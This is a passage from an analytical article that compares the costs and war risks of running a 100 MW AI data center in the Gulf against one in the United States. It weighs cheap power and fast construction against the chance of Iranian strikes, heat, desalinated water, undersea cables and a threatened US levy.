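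The yearly building and equipment costs are half those of the 200 MW project in the levy example and are the same in both columns. The figures exclude staff, taxes and interest on the chips.

| Yearly cost of 100 MW | Gulf, 5 cents | United States, 8 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $44 million | $70 million |
| Building | $120 million | $120 million |
| Chips, servers and networking | $560 million | $560 million |
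| Total | $724 million | $750 million |
| Electricity as a share of the total | 6% | 9% |

The Gulf site saves about $26 million a year, or 3.5% of the American site's total. Paying slightly more for chips could cancel that saving. A developer could also save as much within the United States, where electricity prices vary a lot. In a windy part of Texas, it may pay closer to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour than 8. But a developer that builds its own gas plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection may pay more than 8 cents.

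The yearly saving from cheap power is only about 0.7% of the $3.8 billion that the site and its chips cost. If the chance of losing the whole uninsured site to an attack is more than about 0.7% a year, or once in 145 years, the cheap power isn't worth it. If a war came once a decade, a 7% chance of losing the site in each war would cancel the saving. A strike that wrecked half the equipment would have to be twice as likely to have the same effect. Nobody can estimate these odds well, and 2026 alone is a poor guide to the next twenty years. But Iran hit at least three of Amazon's Gulf sites that year, and it has shown that it knows where Stargate UAE is.

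### Time, heat, water and cables

Speed is the best part of the Gulf's offer, and it is worth more than cheap power. Suppose the American site would earn 20% more than its yearly cost, for a profit of $150 million a year. Opening in the Gulf six months earlier would then bring in an extra $75 million, nearly three years' worth of savings on electricity. G42 and Khazna built their first 200 MW in about eighteen months, and Gulf states can find land and approve power lines without a town council's consent.

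It is less clear how big the head start would be. The average wait for an American grid connection is a misleading comparison because some US developers are bypassing the grid, and the later phases in Abu Dhabi also need new power stations. A six-month lead would also be shorter than the outage at AWS.

Heat is a fairly small financial problem. Chillers use more power when the air outside is 45°C, so a Gulf site needs more electricity for the same computing. If it needed 10% more, the bill in the example would rise by $4.4 million. It would have to need 60% more to wipe out the whole saving. Meeting peak demand is harder, because the grid has to be large enough for the hottest afternoon in August, when the data center and every air conditioner in the country draw the most power together. A cooling failure at such a time would also force the chips to shut down within minutes, which is one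 reason to include backup cooling in a plan against attacks.

Water is also a minor cost. Evaporating 1.5 liters removes about one kilowatt-hour of heat, so a 100 MW site cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 1.3 million cubic meters a year, or $1.3 million worth at $1 per cubic meter. But Gulf water comes largely from desalination plants on the coast, and Inside Telecom notes that a long war would endanger them along with the energy supply. Closed cooling loops, which reuse the same water, avoid much of this dependence but use more electricity.

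Undersea cables are the other weak point. Traffic from Abu Dhabi to Europe mostly crosses the Red Sea, and much of it must first pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Liang listed severed cables among the war's dangers to Gulf data centers. Overland routes through Saudi Arabia help, but they carry less. An American site serving American users doesn't depend on these cables.

The Gulf's location helps some customers. Light in a fiber takes at least 20 milliseconds to make the round trip to Mumbai from Abu Dhabi, and about 130 from Virginia, before any detours. The difference adds up for a card payment that passes between several systems, but hardly anybody would notice it with a chatbot that takes five seconds to write its answer.

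### Which work still suits the Gulf

Training a model benefits least from a Gulf location and puts the most at risk, because it doesn't need nearby users and it concentrates billions of dollars of chips in one place. The work is fairly easy to protect, since a developer can copy a model's current state abroad as often as it likes. Sending 10 terabytes over a 100-gigabit link takes less than fifteen minutes, so a missile strike might erase a few hours of training. But the developer would still lose the machines, and tens of thousands of spare chips are hard to find at short notice. Training in the Gulf therefore makes sense mainly for a developer that can't get power elsewhere for a year or more, or whose landlord owns the chips and carries the war risk.

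The Gulf is better suited to serving users in other countries. An operator can run the same model in Abu Dhabi, Mumbai and Frankfurt and send requests elsewhere when one site fails, so an attack makes the service slower or more expensive but doesn't stop it. That works only if the operator keeps spare capacity at the other sites, which costs money all year. Data centers in Abu Dhabi also have to compete with those in India to serve Indian users.

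Local services have the strongest case for Gulf data centers, because customers that must keep their data in the country will pay for a data center there even if there is a war. After 2026, they need a backup much farther away than the next availability zone. This business is small but likely to survive both war with Iran and Trump's threatened penalties.

A US penalty would hurt training most, where the Gulf's advantage is smallest. For an American company that owned the 100 MW site in the example, a one-time levy of 10% on the building and chips would cost $380 million, more than the company would save on electricity in fourteen years. Paying it could make sense only if the company faced a long wait for power in the US. A company that rented only the building would owe $12 million a year if the levy covered rent, and could still save more than that on electricity.

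The war and the penalty therefore both give American companies reason to rent from Gulf owners and put as little of their own money as possible into the site. Gulf owners would get more business but also take on more of the risk. They are better placed than Amazon to carry some of it, because their governments control the air defenses and can lend when banks won't. But a change of owner would not make the buildings safer. Iran threatened Stargate UAE because its customers and technology are American, even though G42 is building it.
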